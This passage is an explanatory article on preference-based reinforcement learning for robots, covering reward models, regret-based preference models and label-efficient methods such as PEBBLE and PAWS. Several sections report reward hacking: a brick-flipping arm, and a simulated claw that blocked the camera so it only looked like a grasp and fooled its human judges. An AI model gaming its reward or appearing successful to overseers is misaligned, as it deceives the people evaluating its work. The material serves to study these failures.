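# Preference-based reinforcement learning for robot control policies

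## What it means to train a robot from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a family of methods for training a machine from comparisons of its behaviour. A person watches two short recordings of a robot, picks the better one, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A learning algorithm uses these choices to adjust the robot's policy, the function that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Ordinary reinforcement learning also improves a policy by trial and error, but it relies on a reward function, a formula that scores everything the robot does. For many robot tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula well, and PbRL is meant to work without it.

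### Why rewards are hard to write

People can easily see whether a shirt lies flat, but *LaGarNet* (2025) notes that many systems that teach robots to flatten garments each define their own reward. One combines the area the cloth covers with two angles that describe how it lies. Another adds a smoothness score, which requires a separately trained network to compute. A third uses the distance of every cloth particle from its target, which only a simulator can supply.

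Even when an engineer can write a reward formula, the robot may score well without doing the task, a problem usually called reward hacking. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated arm that had to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm earned a reward of 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for completing the stack. At one point the program measured the lift from the wrong spot on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the lifting reward by flipping the brick over. Another time it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the lifting reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

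Rewarding only the finished stack would have removed both loopholes, but the arm learned nothing with that reward because random motion almost never produces a stack. A hand-engineered reward, which a person writes as a formula over the robot's state and actions, therefore has to define the goal and also guide the robot towards it. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists balancing these two functions among the main difficulties of reward design.

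### The vocabulary, with a drawer as the example

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. The state at each instant is the arm's joint angles, the gripper's position, and how far the drawer has moved, or a camera image that shows these less directly. An action is one command to the motors, such as a small shift of the gripper to the left. The policy, usually a neural network, takes in the state and outputs the action. One attempt at opening the drawer produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. A segment is a short clip of a trajectory.

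Given a reward function $r(s,a)$, every step of the attempt earns a number. The return is the sum of these numbers, with later ones discounted:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a factor usually just below 1, so opening the drawer sooner counts for more. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). For the drawer, an engineer might subtract the gripper's distance from the handle, add the distance the drawer has travelled, and add a bonus when it is open. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations* (2019) cites a three-term reward for the similar task of opening a door. The weights on these terms are hard to choose. If the penalty for distance from the handle is too large, the arm may stay at the handle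 without pulling, because pulling risks losing the handle.

Algorithms differ in which attempts they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm uses only attempts by the current policy and discards them after updating it. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from attempts by earlier versions of the policy or by another controller. It stores the steps of these attempts (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it.

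Reusing data matters on a real arm, where every attempt takes time and causes wear. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* shows how much it can help, using a simulated arm that stacks Lego bricks and learns from a hand-written reward. When the arm started with the brick already in its grip and the algorithm ran one update per step, it had made no visible progress on stacking after a million steps. With forty updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 steps.

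Many of these algorithms are actor-critic methods, which train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, and shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates.

### The comparison cycle

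All of this machinery survives in PbRL. What changes is where $r$ comes from. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the procedure the form that much later work follows. For the drawer it goes like this:

1. The arm tries to open the drawer with its current policy, and the computer records the trajectories.
2. A program picks pairs of segments and shows each pair to a person. The pair is a query, and the person's answer is its label.
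3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred segment of each pair the higher total score.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores.
5. The improved policy makes new attempts, which supply new pairs.

In that study the clips lasted one to two seconds. People could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer. The steps ran at the same time, so the robot did not wait for the person. A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone will judge, and the reward model makes training practical by scoring the behavior that nobody has reviewed.

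The cycle of labeling clips and training the policy repeats for two reasons. First, the early clips of the drawer task show an arm flailing near a cabinet. The reward model can learn from them that closer to the handle is better, but it can learn nothing about pulling, because no clip contains a pull. Grips and half-open drawers appear only after the policy has improved. Second, a policy heavily optimized against a fixed reward model tends to exploit the model's errors, and Christiano and colleagues report that collecting fresh labels during training limited this.

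Each time the reward model changes, the rewards stored in a replay buffer go out of date. Christiano and colleagues favoured policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from its recent attempts, because these work better when the reward changes. Later off-policy systems instead recompute the stored rewards, a step known as relabeling.

Some methods do not use a reward model. Wirth and colleagues distinguish methods that learn a numerical score, methods that learn only to predict which of two trajectories the expert would prefer, and methods that fit the policy directly to the labels. The cycle can also run just once, on existing recordings, which is called offline learning.

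Policies trained from comparisons can still hack their reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from the 2017 project in which people watched a simulated claw through a single camera and judged how well it grasped an object. The policy that won their approval held the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. Fitting the labels more closely would not have helped, because the labels themselves favoured this behaviour.

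### Other ways for a person to teach

To compare two clips, a person only has to recognise the better one. Showing the robot what to do is difficult when its arm has many joints. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) points out that the demonstrator has to get the configuration of the whole arm right at every moment, not just the path of the gripper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that methods which infer a reward from demonstrations struggle to outdo the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

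Comparisons provide less information than demonstrations. A five-second demonstration at twenty commands a second contains a hundred examples of what to do in a given state, while a plain choice between two clips yields at most one bit. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call preference learning very inefficient for this reason and use both kinds of data. Much of the technical work in the field aims to reduce the number of labels needed.

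Corrections lie in between. In the 2013 system of Jain and colleagues, a user could take hold of a Baxter robot's arm and move one bad waypoint of a planned motion to a better place. The corrected motion did not have to be good, only better than the original, so each correction gave the system a comparison between the two. *OHP-RL* (2026) applies the same idea to a real robot that presses a bell, pushes a ball and moves a sandbag. A person occasionally takes over from the running policy, and the system turns these interventions into pairwise preferences, which it uses alongside an automatic check for success.

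Numerical ratings, unlike comparisons, express how much better one attempt is than another, but the numbers are often arbitrary. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, give an example from robot soccer, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning.

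Even simple success-or-failure labels can be inconsistent. In a towel-folding experiment on a real Franka arm, *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) reports that human inspection sometimes gave different labels to end states that looked alike. Someone comparing two such towels could call them a tie, which should do less harm than inconsistent labels.

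Comparisons are also difficult when each clip is better in a different way. For example, one clip might show the drawer opening fast with a scrape along the front, while the other shows it opening slowly and cleanly. The framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues allows such pairs to be incomparable, but most training methods require a single answer. Long tasks make the problem worse because more things can go well in one recording and badly in the other. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) addresses this by letting annotators name the qualities that matter, such as speed, smoothness or damage, and compare the robot's attempts on each one separately.

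### From ranked policies to large robot models

Two groups introduced the idea independently in 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Preference-Based Policy Learning* was aimed at swarm robots, for which a faithful simulator is hard to build and a human can hardly demonstrate the desired behaviour. The robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the algorithm used the ranking to estimate policy quality and guide its search for the next candidate. The experiments, however, used a simulator, with a rule in place of the expert. In a maze, the method reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrated policies, compared with 140 for a search that had the rule judge every candidate. The method in Cheng et al.'s *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) learned to rank the actions available in a given state, and Fürnkranz and colleagues extended that work into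 a formal framework the following year.

Two more papers from 2012 brought the method closer to its present form. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added active selection of what to show the expert. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short clips that began in the same state. Its expert was also a program, which had a target policy and tended to favour the clip closer to it.

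Work with real people and real robots began with manipulation. The 2013 Baxter system learned a score $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, a weighted sum of hand-designed features of a motion $y$ in a scene $x$, such as how far the object tilts or how close a knife passes to a bystander. After each piece of feedback, the algorithm moved the weights towards the features of the improved motion and away from those of the original. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended this to a second robot, the PR2, and added 35 household tasks to the 16 grocery checkout tasks. Users could train the robots in a few minutes. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presented a system for vehicles that constructed driving trajectories for people to compare, so that each answer would rule out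 as many candidate rewards as possible, and tested the method in a user study.

This approach can only use features that somebody has thought of in advance. Christiano and colleagues replaced them with a neural network and went from problems with four degrees of freedom to simulated bodies with dozens. Having people compare short clips instead of whole trajectories helped the study collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments, for less than ten times the human effort. Its techniques later became familiar from language models as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann and colleagues use RLHF more broadly than preference-based reinforcement learning, to include ratings, corrections and advice, though usage varies.

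Since 2024, methods have often started with a policy that already has some skill. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. Such a model may already open most drawers on the first try, and preferences are used to fine-tune how it opens them. Several of these methods adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique from language models that makes preferred outputs more probable relative to rejected ones and needs no separate reward model. Preferences are also used to train smaller policies, including diffusion policies, which produce actions by turning random noise into a motion in steps. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026), like the earlier system DeformPAM (2024), applies preferences to handling cloth and other soft objects.

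### Where the numbers come from

Papers in this area often use four simulated test beds. The DeepMind Control Suite has bodies, such as a walker and a cheetah, that must balance, run or reach, and each task has a built-in reward. Meta-World has 50 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. D4RL is a collection of recorded datasets for offline learning, mostly of simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation. LIBERO has 130 manipulation tasks with written instructions, and researchers commonly use it to test VLAs.

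In most published PbRL results on such test beds, the labels come from a scripted teacher rather than a human judge. This program reads the simulator's built-in reward and labels as preferred whichever segment earned more. Christiano and colleagues ran one beside their human contractors and called it a synthetic oracle. A scripted teacher answers thousands of queries at once, for free, and treats every method under test the same way. But it requires an existing reward function, which PbRL was meant to make unnecessary. In its simplest form it also makes no mistakes, and a claw in front of a camera would not affect its labels. A success rate with a scripted teacher therefore measures how well a method recovers a known formula from clean answers. Relatively few papers test whether the same method would work with a tired person watching a real drawer.

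## How comparisons become a reward function

A person who compares two clips only picks the better one, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for every step the robot takes. Most methods assume that each step has a hidden reward and that people usually pick the clip with the higher total reward. Training then searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

### From a label to a loss

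Let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the reward model's score for one step. Its score for a whole segment $A$ is the sum $\hat R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, gives each option a positive strength and assumes that people choose it in proportion to that strength. If the strength of a segment is $e^{\hat R}$, the chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

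$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{\hat R(A)}$ gives the second form, which is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a large difference gives a probability near 0 or 1.

If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of such terms. Maximizing that product is the same as minimizing its negative logarithm, the cross-entropy loss:

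$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if they chose $B$, and usually 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose clip $A$ shows the arm hooking the drawer handle and clip $B$ shows it stopping short, and the current reward model's predicted rewards sum to 1.2 for $A$ and 0.5 for $B$. The difference is 0.7, so the predicted chance that a person picks $A$ is about 0.67. If the person picks $A$, the loss is $-\ln 0.67$, or about 0.40. If they pick $B$, it is $-\ln 0.33$, or about 1.10.

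The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in sums is $P(A \succ B) - y$. In the example, the slope is −0.33 for the expected label and +0.67 for the unexpected one, so a label that contradicts the model's prediction changes the scores about twice as strongly. Because the segment score is a plain sum, the loss has the same slope with respect to the predicted reward at every step in a clip, so the step where the gripper caught the handle gets no more credit than the idle steps before it.

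### What the labels cannot determine

Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 1 to the score of every step raises the totals of two 50-step clips by 50 each, so the difference between the totals stays the same, and so does the loss.

This does no harm if every attempt lasts equally long, but it can reverse the task if attempts can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world that subtracts 1 point per step until the agent reaches a goal. If each step adds 1 point instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In the drawer task, an arm that gets a positive score at every step could do better by hovering at the handle than by opening the drawer and ending the attempt. Knox and colleagues found that, without a workaround, the standard model did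 catastrophically badly in grid worlds whose episodes could end early, with both synthetic and human labels. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often force all attempts to the same length.

The comparisons can also leave the scale of the reward undetermined. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by ten lowers the loss. In the example, the difference would grow from 0.7 to 7 and the loss would fall from 0.40 to about 0.001. With perfectly consistent labels, no finite scale is best, and training stops only because of limits such as early stopping or a penalty on large network weights.

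Multiplying every reward by the same factor does not change which policy is best. Consistent labels also hide the proportions between rewards, which is more serious because those proportions can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of a win or a 10-point loss. The gamble is the better choice if a win is worth 11 points, but not if it is worth 9. A labeler who never errs ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases, so the labels are identical although the best action differs. If a labeler errs more often on close calls, the error rate indicates how far apart the outcomes are. A flawless scripted teacher can therefore be less informative about these proportions than a fallible person, provided the person's errors follow the Bradley–Terry curve.

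### One label for many steps

A sum of 1.2 over three steps could come from scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4; 0, 0 and 1.2; or 2.0, −0.4 and −0.4. All three fit the label equally well, but the robot would learn different things from each. Working out which steps deserve the credit is the temporal credit assignment problem. Comparing many overlapping segments narrows the possibilities, but many still fit a few hundred labels.

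Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned two assumptions behind the plain sum. One is that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, although a person watching a clip remembers what came before. The other is that all steps count equally, although people are sensitive to striking moments. Their preference model replaces the sum with

$$\hat R(A) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

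where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the segment up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment.

The network consists of a causal transformer and a preference attention layer. In the causal transformer, the architecture of GPT language models, the output for each step can depend on earlier steps but not on later ones. The preference attention layer turns each output into a query, a key and a value. The value is a single number, the reward $\hat r_t$. The layer compares every query with every key, normalizes the results so that they sum to one, and averages them to get the weights. A grasp halfway through a clip can therefore receive a large weight because of what happened after it. The training loss is still the cross-entropy loss above.

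Once the model is trained, however, Kim and colleagues drop the weights and use only $\hat r_t$ as the reward. The policy still learns from individual per-step scores, even though training constrained only their weighted combination.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The plain sum has another weakness, which better credit assignment cannot fix. Suppose the true reward is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. One clip shows the arm moving towards the handle, and another shows it moving away. Both clips sum to 0, so the standard model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, but nearly everyone would choose the first.

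Knox and colleagues call the sum of rewards within a segment its partial return and propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best possible policy would collect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ first and acting perfectly afterwards. The optimal advantage $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is the total shortfall:

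$$\text{regret}(A) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

When the outcome of every action is certain, a segment's regret equals $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ minus the sum of the rewards collected and $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$. Regret therefore depends on where the segment ends as well as on the rewards collected along the way. The probability of preferring $A$ is again a logistic function, now of how much lower its regret is than the other segment's. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels generated by this model identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, even if the labels contain no errors.

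To find out which model describes people better, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first learned the rules of a simulated delivery task by driving a van around a grid, with every reward expressed in dollars. They then compared pairs of short segments. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. The advantage is consistent but small. The participants also knew the reward function, which someone judging a real robot would not.

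The difference mattered most when labels were scarce. With about 20 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The data collection somewhat favored the partial-return model, though. After it produced policies worse than random movement on the first batch of segments, the researchers collected a second batch specifically to improve its results.

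One objection to regret is that it requires the labeler to know what the best policy would do. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a compromise. In its model, people add up the rewards in the clip and then estimate how well the policy they are watching would do from the last step onwards. This still favours the arm that moves towards the handle, but the labeler only has to extrapolate from behaviour they have just seen.

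It may be possible to get people to judge segments the way a preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this in human studies with a similar driving task. When participants were shown each segment's regret or partial return, or were trained to judge by one of the two, their answers closely matched the chosen model. Showing these values is only a proof of concept, since it requires the true reward. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some models and settings. In a follow-up, people trained to use one model did not carry it over to a new task, possibly because the procedure tired them. The instructions given to annotators are therefore part of the method, since they can change what a label means.

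Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* why the plain sum has worked even if people judge by regret. Under either model, the loss fits a function whose sum over a segment explains the choices. If the choices follow regret, that function approximates the optimal advantage, and the standard method then mistakenly uses it as a reward. The exact advantage would work well as a reward because it leaves the best policies unchanged, and the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is already the right one. A learned approximation is riskier because a best action may score slightly above zero, and the robot can then collect reward by repeating a loop of such actions. Contrastive preference learning, a direct preference method, starts from the regret model and needs no separate reward model.

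### Training on whole segments

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, accept that per-step scores are unreliable and avoid using them one at a time. They train an advantage function on labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so that it learns to rank segments. Most methods would next ask this function about single steps, a kind of input on which it never had to be right. PAWS gives it whole segments instead and trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on segments that have a higher total advantage:

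$$\max_\pi \sum_{\tau} e^{A(\tau)/\lambda} \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $A(\tau)$ is the sum of the learned advantages over segment $\tau$, and $\lambda$ controls how selective the imitation is. A very large $\lambda$ gives good and bad segments equal weight, while a very small one makes training rely on a handful of segments. The method sets $\lambda$ so that the weighting is equivalent to using a chosen share of the data, which is 10% in the manipulation experiments.

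Those experiments used ten Meta-World tasks and no new robot experience. The recordings came from four policies of different skill. For labels, a scripted expert chose the segment whose actions the best of these policies would have been more likely to take. The baselines included behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, and P-IQL, which gives per-step scores to an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. These are the average success rates in simulation:

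| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Inverse preference learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |

With 50 labels, PAWS is barely ahead of Preference Transformer. With 500 labels, its lead is clearer, though not on every task. For opening a drawer, contrastive preference learning reached 79% and the better version of PAWS reached 75%. With 50 labels on the same task, both versions of PAWS did worse than behaviour cloning.

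A more direct test of the idea keeps the advantage function and changes only how the policy uses it. With 500 scripted labels, weighting whole segments gave 78% success, while weighting single steps gave 67% with the simple network and 63% with the transformer. In another test, the researchers trained the transformer on 64-step segments and then shortened the segments it scored during policy training. Success fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8.

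This approach suits the data because each segment came from a single policy. The actions within a segment were therefore about equally good, and giving them all the same weight loses little. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that single-step weights would probably do better if good and bad actions alternated within a segment. A clip in which the arm reaches the handle cleanly and then slips off it mixes good and bad actions in this way.

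In a small additional test, ten people each labeled 50 pairs for two of the simulated tasks. On the door-opening task, the best version of PAWS reached 86%, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer. On the button-pressing task, they reached 57% and 55%, respectively.

### Fitting the labels for the wrong reason

A reward model can predict labels almost perfectly and still train a useless policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this with three simulated arms, which had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, and scratch an itch. The recordings came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and the simulator's true reward supplied 52,326 labels per task. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

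| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward model scored the failed policies trained on it higher than the successful ones, so the learning algorithm was not at fault. On the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement was weakly and coincidentally correlated with high reward in the recordings, and spinning moved the joints faster than they ever moved there.

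The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's mouth and sometimes continued past it to behind the head. The model had learned to use the signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, instead of the distance between them. Both measures fitted the labels equally well because the spoon approached from the front in nearly every recording. Relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right one is usually called *causal confusion*, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses *reward confusion* for cases that arise while learning a reward.

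Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the model needed. Hiding relevant inputs was worse. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth while spilling the contents on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% without information about the food, so that information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

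Tien and colleagues also added errors to the labels, for example by flipping one in ten. Policies got much worse while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%. Accuracy on pairs that resemble the training data therefore cannot show whether a reward model is safe to optimize. In these experiments, the researchers collected all labels before training the policy, so the reward model never received new comparisons of the spinning arm that might have corrected it.

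Another remedy is to ask people why they prefer a clip. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short sentence to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A trainable network represents each trajectory as a vector $\phi$, and a frozen language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

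$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\, \psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

$\phi_\parallel$ and $\phi_\perp$ contribute separately to the reward. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the contribution of $\phi_\parallel$, so the stated reason has to explain the choice. In the stricter of two versions, a second loss penalizes any difference between the two trajectories' $\phi_\perp$ contributions. A third term keeps $\phi_\parallel$ from making up the entire reward.

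The test used a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still scored the right trajectory higher. A program supplied the labels and reasons for 1,000 pairs per task.

With the original colours, every method scored at least 94%. After the swap, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on both tasks was right on 60% of picking pairs and 82% of placing pairs, while the stricter version of the new method was right on 82% and 94%. Using the same reasons only as an additional training target gave 62% for picking and 80% for placing, so the gain came from how the new method used the reasons. The choice of tasks also mattered. Within the picking task alone, "larger" and "red" always coincide, so the network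 could have represented colour along the direction of the reason. The reason separates size from colour only because the same sentence also accompanies a blue cube in the placing task.

The effect was larger when the model learned from camera images. After the swap, a model trained only on picking was right 17% of the time, far below chance, because it had learned to follow the colour. With four tasks, the ordinary model reached 53% on picking and the new method 96%. In the four-task test without images, however, the ordinary model did better on pulling a cube, scoring 91% compared with 86% for the stricter version of the new method.

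The method does not need a reason for every label. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on picking after the swap was still 78%. Adding more labels without reasons helped less. Doubling the number of pairs to 2,000 per task raised the ordinary model to 69% and the new method to 91%. However, all these reasons were true by construction. Hwang and colleagues expect reasons from people to be noisier and to cost more to collect, and they have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

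## Needing fewer labels: pretraining, relabeling, pseudo-labels and augmentation

Asking people for reasons makes each label more informative but takes more of their time. Making better use of the robot's own experience also saves labels, without taking any of people's time. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) point out in *PEBBLE* that people in the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues judged less than 1% of what the robot did, and the reward model learned nothing from the rest. PEBBLE changed how the robot gathers and reuses its experience, and most later label-saving methods for robots that learn by trial and error build on it.

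### Exploring before the first query

Two clips of an untrained robot arm twitching are hard to compare, so PEBBLE delays the first query for about 10,000 steps. During that time, the robot earns an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.

The aim is to maximize the entropy of the visited states, $\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, which is large when the visits spread evenly over many states. The density $p(s)$ is unknown, but distances between states give an estimate of it. Suppose the robot has visited $N$ states, each described by $q$ numbers, and let $s_i^k$ be the $k$-th nearest neighbour of state $s_i$. A ball around $s_i$ that just reaches this neighbour contains about $k$ of the $N$ states, so the density there is roughly $k$ divided by $N$ times the ball's volume. The volume grows with the $q$-th power of the radius. Taking the negative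 logarithm and dropping everything that is the same for all states leaves

$$\hat{\mathcal{H}}(s) \propto \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \log \lVert s_i - s_i^{k} \rVert$$

PEBBLE uses each term of this sum as the reward for visiting a state:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

The neighbours come from the whole replay buffer. If the arm has spent thousands of steps in one corner, another step there has a very close neighbour and gets little reward, while the first touch of the handle is far from everything in the buffer and gets a large one. The formula measures only novelty, so a strange and useless pose can get as much reward as a grip on the handle. Even so, a labeller can compare a clip of a grip with a clip of a strange pose more easily than two clips of twitching.

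After this phase, PEBBLE alternates between collecting labels and training the policy. On the walker and cheetah tasks with a budget of 1,400 labels, for example, the teacher answers 140 queries every 20,000 steps. PEBBLE favours pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference is uncertain. The reward model consists of three networks trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, each with an output between −1 and 1. These bounds limit the scale of the rewards, which perfectly consistent labels would leave undetermined.

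### Why old rewards do harm

PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also encourages varied actions. It stores each step in a replay buffer with the reward that the reward model predicts at that time.

Suppose the reward model first gives the arm 0.8 per step for hovering at the drawer handle, because the early clips show nothing better. Later clips show the arm pulling the drawer, and training on the new labels lowers the score for hovering to 0.1. If half the hovering steps in the buffer still carry the old score, the critic learns from an average reward of 0.45. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward that continues forever adds up to 100 times its value per step, so the critic values endless hovering at about 45 instead of 10. The policy may then keep hovering despite the lower score from the current reward model.

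Rewards stored from an older reward model can harm training even if the older and newer models agree on every comparison. Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the reward, so the newer model may score every step 0.3 higher than the older one. In a buffer that mixes rewards from both models, recent steps would then look better than equally good old ones.

PEBBLE relabels the entire replay buffer after each update of the reward model. This takes computing time but requires no new preference labels or robot experience. It also makes steps from the exploration phase useful to the policy, because relabeling replaces their novelty rewards with estimates of how well they serve the task.

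### What PEBBLE achieved

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 method, which uses the on-policy algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the policy. They used simulated robots and a scripted teacher that supplied the labels. On three locomotion tasks (a running cheetah, a walking biped and a walking quadruped), PEBBLE with 1,400 labels performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO received up to 2,100 labels but performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward. Comparing each method with its true-reward version is fairer than comparing the two directly, because SAC generally needs less experience than PPO.

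PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks, but with many more labels. It was given between 2,500 and 10,000 for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and at least 25,000 for opening a drawer and for the Sweep Into task. People in the 2017 study took three to five seconds per answer, so 25,000 labels would take between 21 and 35 hours.

The researchers trained the quadruped with 1,400 labels, adding one part of the method at a time to see what each contributed. Relabeling improved performance considerably, and adding the exploration phase sped up learning and further improved the final policy. Exploration also helped Preference PPO on two of the three locomotion tasks. In a separate test, the quadruped learned more from labels for longer segments than from labels for single steps.

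The researchers also acted as teachers, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They used 50 labels to teach a simulated cart to swing a pole, 50 to teach a one-legged hopper to do a backflip, and 200 to teach the quadruped to wave a front leg. The benchmark has no reward for the backflip or the leg wave. The built-in reward for walking let the biped earn the maximum score while using only one leg, but 200 human labels produced a gait that used both. However, these teachers had designed the algorithm and judged the results by eye.

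### Letting the reward model label pairs

The replay buffer contains far more pairs of clips than anyone will compare. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, add some of them to the training data without asking the teacher. The reward model predicts which clip in an unlabeled pair is better, and if it is confident enough, the prediction becomes a pseudo-label $\hat y$. Let $\ell(A, B, y)$ be the cross-entropy loss for one pair. The combined loss is

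$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A, B, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(p > \tau)\; \ell(A', B', \hat y)\big]$$

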